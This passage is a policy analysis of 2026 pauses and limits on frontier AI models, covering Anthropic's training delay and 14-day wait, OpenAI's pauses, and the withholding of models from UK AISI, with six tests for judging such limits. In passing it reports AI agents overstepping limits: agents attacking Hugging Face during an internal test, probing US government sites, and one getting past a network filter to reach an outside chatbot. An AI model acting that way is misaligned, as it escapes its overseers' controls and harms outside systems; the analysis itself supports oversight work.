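A limit on new models is easy to avoid if the developer decides which models are new. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's rules, under which the company decides which work makes models more capable and which makes them safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

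Anthropic's recent releases show how much the definition of a new model matters. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that it had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models. The two versions may have come out before the pause began, or Anthropic may have counted them as updates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the pause and the updates but doesn't explain how they relate.

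The best response to developers who avoid review by calling a new model an update is to take that decision away from them. A public agency could define a new model by how much it differs from the last one that had a full review, and reviewers could check a random sample of the models that developers classed as updates. This would not stop all gaming of the rules, but developers could no longer exempt a model just by giving it a minor version number.

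A release gate also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which is why Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued for testing during training. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence for his view. The agents that carried it out were taking part in an internal test, so no rule about releases would have prevented it.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block internal training and use where they judged the risk unacceptable. But a company makes many checkpoints, and reviewing them all would overwhelm any reviewer. A workable rule would probably apply when a company starts to use a model widely, or first gives it access to the internet or important systems. Only people inside the company are likely to notice when that happens. Embedded evaluators could do so if their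 access covered internal deployments.

### How governments and established firms could misuse one

A government can create a backlog by underfunding its reviewers, then cite the backlog to justify refusing or postponing reviews. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a broader version of this objection. Freedom Bunker reports that he calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and complains that the essay contains nothing about keeping officials honest.

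A lack of money can block requests without officials having to reject them, as has happened under the US Endangered Species Act. Anyone can ask the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species under the act. The service may answer that protection is "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species deserves it but other cases come first. Congress has capped spending on these decisions since the late 1990s, and some species waited for decades.

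The best reply is that the same law lets outsiders file petitions and sue over delays. Environmental groups used this to obtain a settlement in 2011 in which the service agreed to decide on 251 waiting species by 2016. A right to demand a decision stops a government from leaving cases in the queue forever without explanation, although it adds no reviewers and lawsuits can take staff time away from reviews. CAISI's funding stayed the same for three years while its work grew, and AI companies and the public have no comparable way to challenge the result.

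If a regulator stops taking submissions for long enough, the effect is the same as a ban, even though no legislature has passed one. In January 2024 the Biden administration stopped deciding on new permits to export natural gas to many countries while it updated its studies. Louisiana and 15 other states sued, arguing that the pause was an unlawful ban, and in July a federal judge blocked it. The administration said it was a temporary halt to improve the evidence, and it published the study that December. Both descriptions were plausible in the spring of 2024, when nobody outside the administration could tell how long the pause would last, and a fixed end date would have settled much of the argument.

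The usual proposal for AI is to require a court order to halt a model. Tech Trenches, citing press reports, describes a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for such an order. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That requirement would have protected developers from arbitrary bans. But a reviewer with two weeks and a few specialists could rarely prove such a risk, so the bill would have left almost every release to the developer's judgment.

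The last objection is that limits protect established firms. Le Pogam says that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" in his September essay, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Tech Trenches makes the economic argument most clearly. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, can easily afford the fixed costs of testing, embedded evaluators and waiting. A smaller company trying to catch up would pay the same with far less money.

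Amodei's answer is that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This protects small firms that have no plans to compete with Anthropic, but not a firm that is about to start competing with it. A $10 million review would cost about 0.01% of what Anthropic raised, but 5% of the funds of a company with $200 million. Public funding for first-time submissions would remove most of this difference. If a regulator capped submissions and based each company's share on how many models it had submitted in the past, newcomers would get almost nothing. A lottery, or a few places reserved for companies that have never submitted a model, would be fairer.

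### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's two limits of autumn 2026, the release pause and the six-week delay, apply to different models and affect reviewers in different ways. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats them as a single measure.

The six-week delay moved the start of a model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay and that it will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Because the model does not exist yet, nobody inside or outside the company can use it in the meantime, so the delay is a real limit on development and not a way to avoid review. It does not reduce the number of models that reviewers will eventually have to test.

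Anthropic is also using the time to add people to safety work. According to Mathur, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Some of them will presumably help the company's own reviewers, but the reports do not give a number.

Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. But Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. METR's team inside Anthropic could confirm the dates if its access covers them.

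The release pause covers models that Anthropic has already trained. The company is holding back their general release until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. For one frontier model, it also limited use by its own staff while it continued testing. The limit on staff use matters because without it, staff could have used the model for months while the public figures showed no release and no missing review.

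Anthropic's third measure is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law that would initially set the period at 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

The 14 days contain ten weekdays, half the period that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A 60-day wait would contain about 43 weekdays, enough for a deep review and some fixes. Either wait would help only if reviewers had access to the model during it, and Anthropic's rule, as reported, does not require a review before the wait ends. The model can also do other work inside the company from the first day.

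The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the waiting period almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days at most. He admits that six is a guess, but even with 12 generations the delay would be at most 168 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors have to as well. The wait is easier to defend as a trial of the procedure, which could show whether a company can keep a new model out of some of its research. Showing this would require a record of which projects used the model, and Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not mention anyone keeping one.

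It is also hard to tell how much these limits hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic kept selling its existing products throughout.

### OpenAI's pauses

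OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents did things they were not supposed to do. In August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

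In September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Work would resume once the company was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

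The September pause is unusual because it covered evaluation. A company that stopped testing its models while it continued to use them would be avoiding scrutiny. OpenAI said it was stopping both testing and use, at least where the models could use tools, and its evaluations had been dangerous themselves. Under its statement, OpenAI would decide which models counted as its most capable and when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also did not say whether outside reviewers would keep their access during the pause, when they could have tested an unchanging version of a model without the usual rush.

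On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The halt reduced the number of releases by one and left coverage of public models unchanged. It reduced the number of models in use only if OpenAI's own staff did not use GPT-6.1 Astra afterwards.

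On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a promise that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in the promise. Such a promise may be sincere, but nobody could use it to judge whether a particular model should have been withheld from release.

### Keeping models from the British testers

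Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. American testers did get access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports Anthropic's explanation that only a set of US organisations had the model. British officials told the *Financial Times* they saw a wider protectionist shift.

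Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report came as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

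A senior US official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release early that month. American testers may have finished with Astra in time for UK AISI to start, or officials may have applied the policy less consistently than they said.

The administration said it wanted to examine the models and protect American systems before foreign partners received them. That is a reasonable argument for a model like Mythos 5.1, which few organisations had and which might have helped an attacker. The argument is much weaker for a model that goes on general sale the same week, because anyone abroad who can buy access then poses a larger risk than British government testers.

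The order of testing also affects how much time the second reviewer gets. If a company plans to release a model 20 days after it is ready and American testers take all 20, UK AISI gets none. If the two governments agree to test one after the other, both can review the model only if the company delays the release long enough for both. Otherwise they should test at the same time.

Coverage as defined earlier could miss this loss. If the American agencies did a full review of Opus 5.5, it counts as covered, although it had one government review instead of two. CAISI had also stopped publishing its assessments, so its findings could not make up for the missing British ones. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for each reviewer when a model normally gets several outside reviews.

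The administration soon withdrew the request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name all of the models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever tested the ones it had missed. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

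### Six tests for a limit

Any limit on submissions should be judged mainly by what happens to the models it keeps out. If nobody uses them, a bad limit delays useful products and costs companies money. If people use them anyway, the public bears the risk, so the limit needs much stronger safeguards.

Someone other than the developer should decide whether a model is exempt from review, because an exemption saves the developer time and spares it bad news. There is less reason to object when a developer decides alone to hold back its own model, since it gives something up by doing so.

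Reviewers should also test some of the exempted models, chosen at random. If a developer has wrongly exempted five dangerous models and reviewers test one exempted model in ten, they have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. Testing one in four raises that to about 76%. Reviewers may still miss the danger in a model they test, so these figures are upper limits on the chance of detecting a wrongful exemption.

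Enough of the rule should be public for an outsider to predict which models it covers. If part of it has to stay secret, an inspector with security clearance could check how officials applied it and publish the number of models they exempted.

The limit should expire on a stated date, not "when we are satisfied", unless somebody renews it with reasons. When an exemption from review expires, models should go back to full review. When a pause on use expires, somebody should have to decide what happens to the models, so that they don't go into use unchecked by default.

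Finally, an outsider should be able to demand a review of a model that the limit excludes. For example, each national testing institute could have the right to demand reviews of two excluded models a year. This would take little of the reviewers' time, but a developer could never be sure that a particular model would escape review.

The table applies these tests to the cases above, as far as companies' statements and press reports describe them.

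| Test | Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait | OpenAI's September pause | Mythos 5.1 withheld from UK AISI | US request to withhold models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use stop as well as review? | Yes, the model does not exist yet | Only for research on more capable models | Yes for training and tool use of the most capable models | No, approved partners used it | No, companies released the models |
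| Who sets the limit? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | The White House |
| Are exempted models sampled? | Not needed | None reported | None reported | American testers had access | American testing was to come first |
| Is the rule public? | Yes, but not the original schedule | Yes | Partly, with no list of models | No, Anthropic explained it afterwards | No, it became known through the press |
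| Does it expire? | In January, unless Anthropic extends it | After 14 days for each model | When OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | No date given | No date given, but withdrawn within weeks |
| Can an outsider demand a review? | Not needed | No right reported | No right reported | No, although Parliament got an explanation | No right reported |

Anthropic's training delay is a legitimate limit, although outsiders have to trust the company about the dates. If Anthropic exaggerated the delay, it would damage its reputation for honesty but would not reduce the evaluation coverage of models in use.

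OpenAI's September pause also looks legitimate because it stopped the risky activity itself. Its open-ended terms would become a problem if the company quietly resumed some of the work. A short notice naming each model and the date it went back into use would solve most of that problem.

The 14-day wait is mostly a missed opportunity, since Anthropic could have required outside reviewers to finish a set list of tests before the wait ended. It is not a way to avoid scrutiny, because it does not keep any model from reviewers.

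Both British cases fail the most important test, because the models went into use while a reviewer that would normally have tested them could not. American testing limited the damage, and a security reason for delaying foreign access to Mythos 5.1 is at least plausible. The White House request was worse than Anthropic's decision because it applied to several models and two companies, and its terms were never published. If the administration had put the same policy in writing, with a 30-day limit and a promise that releases would wait for the British tests, it could have met its security aims without preventing any review.
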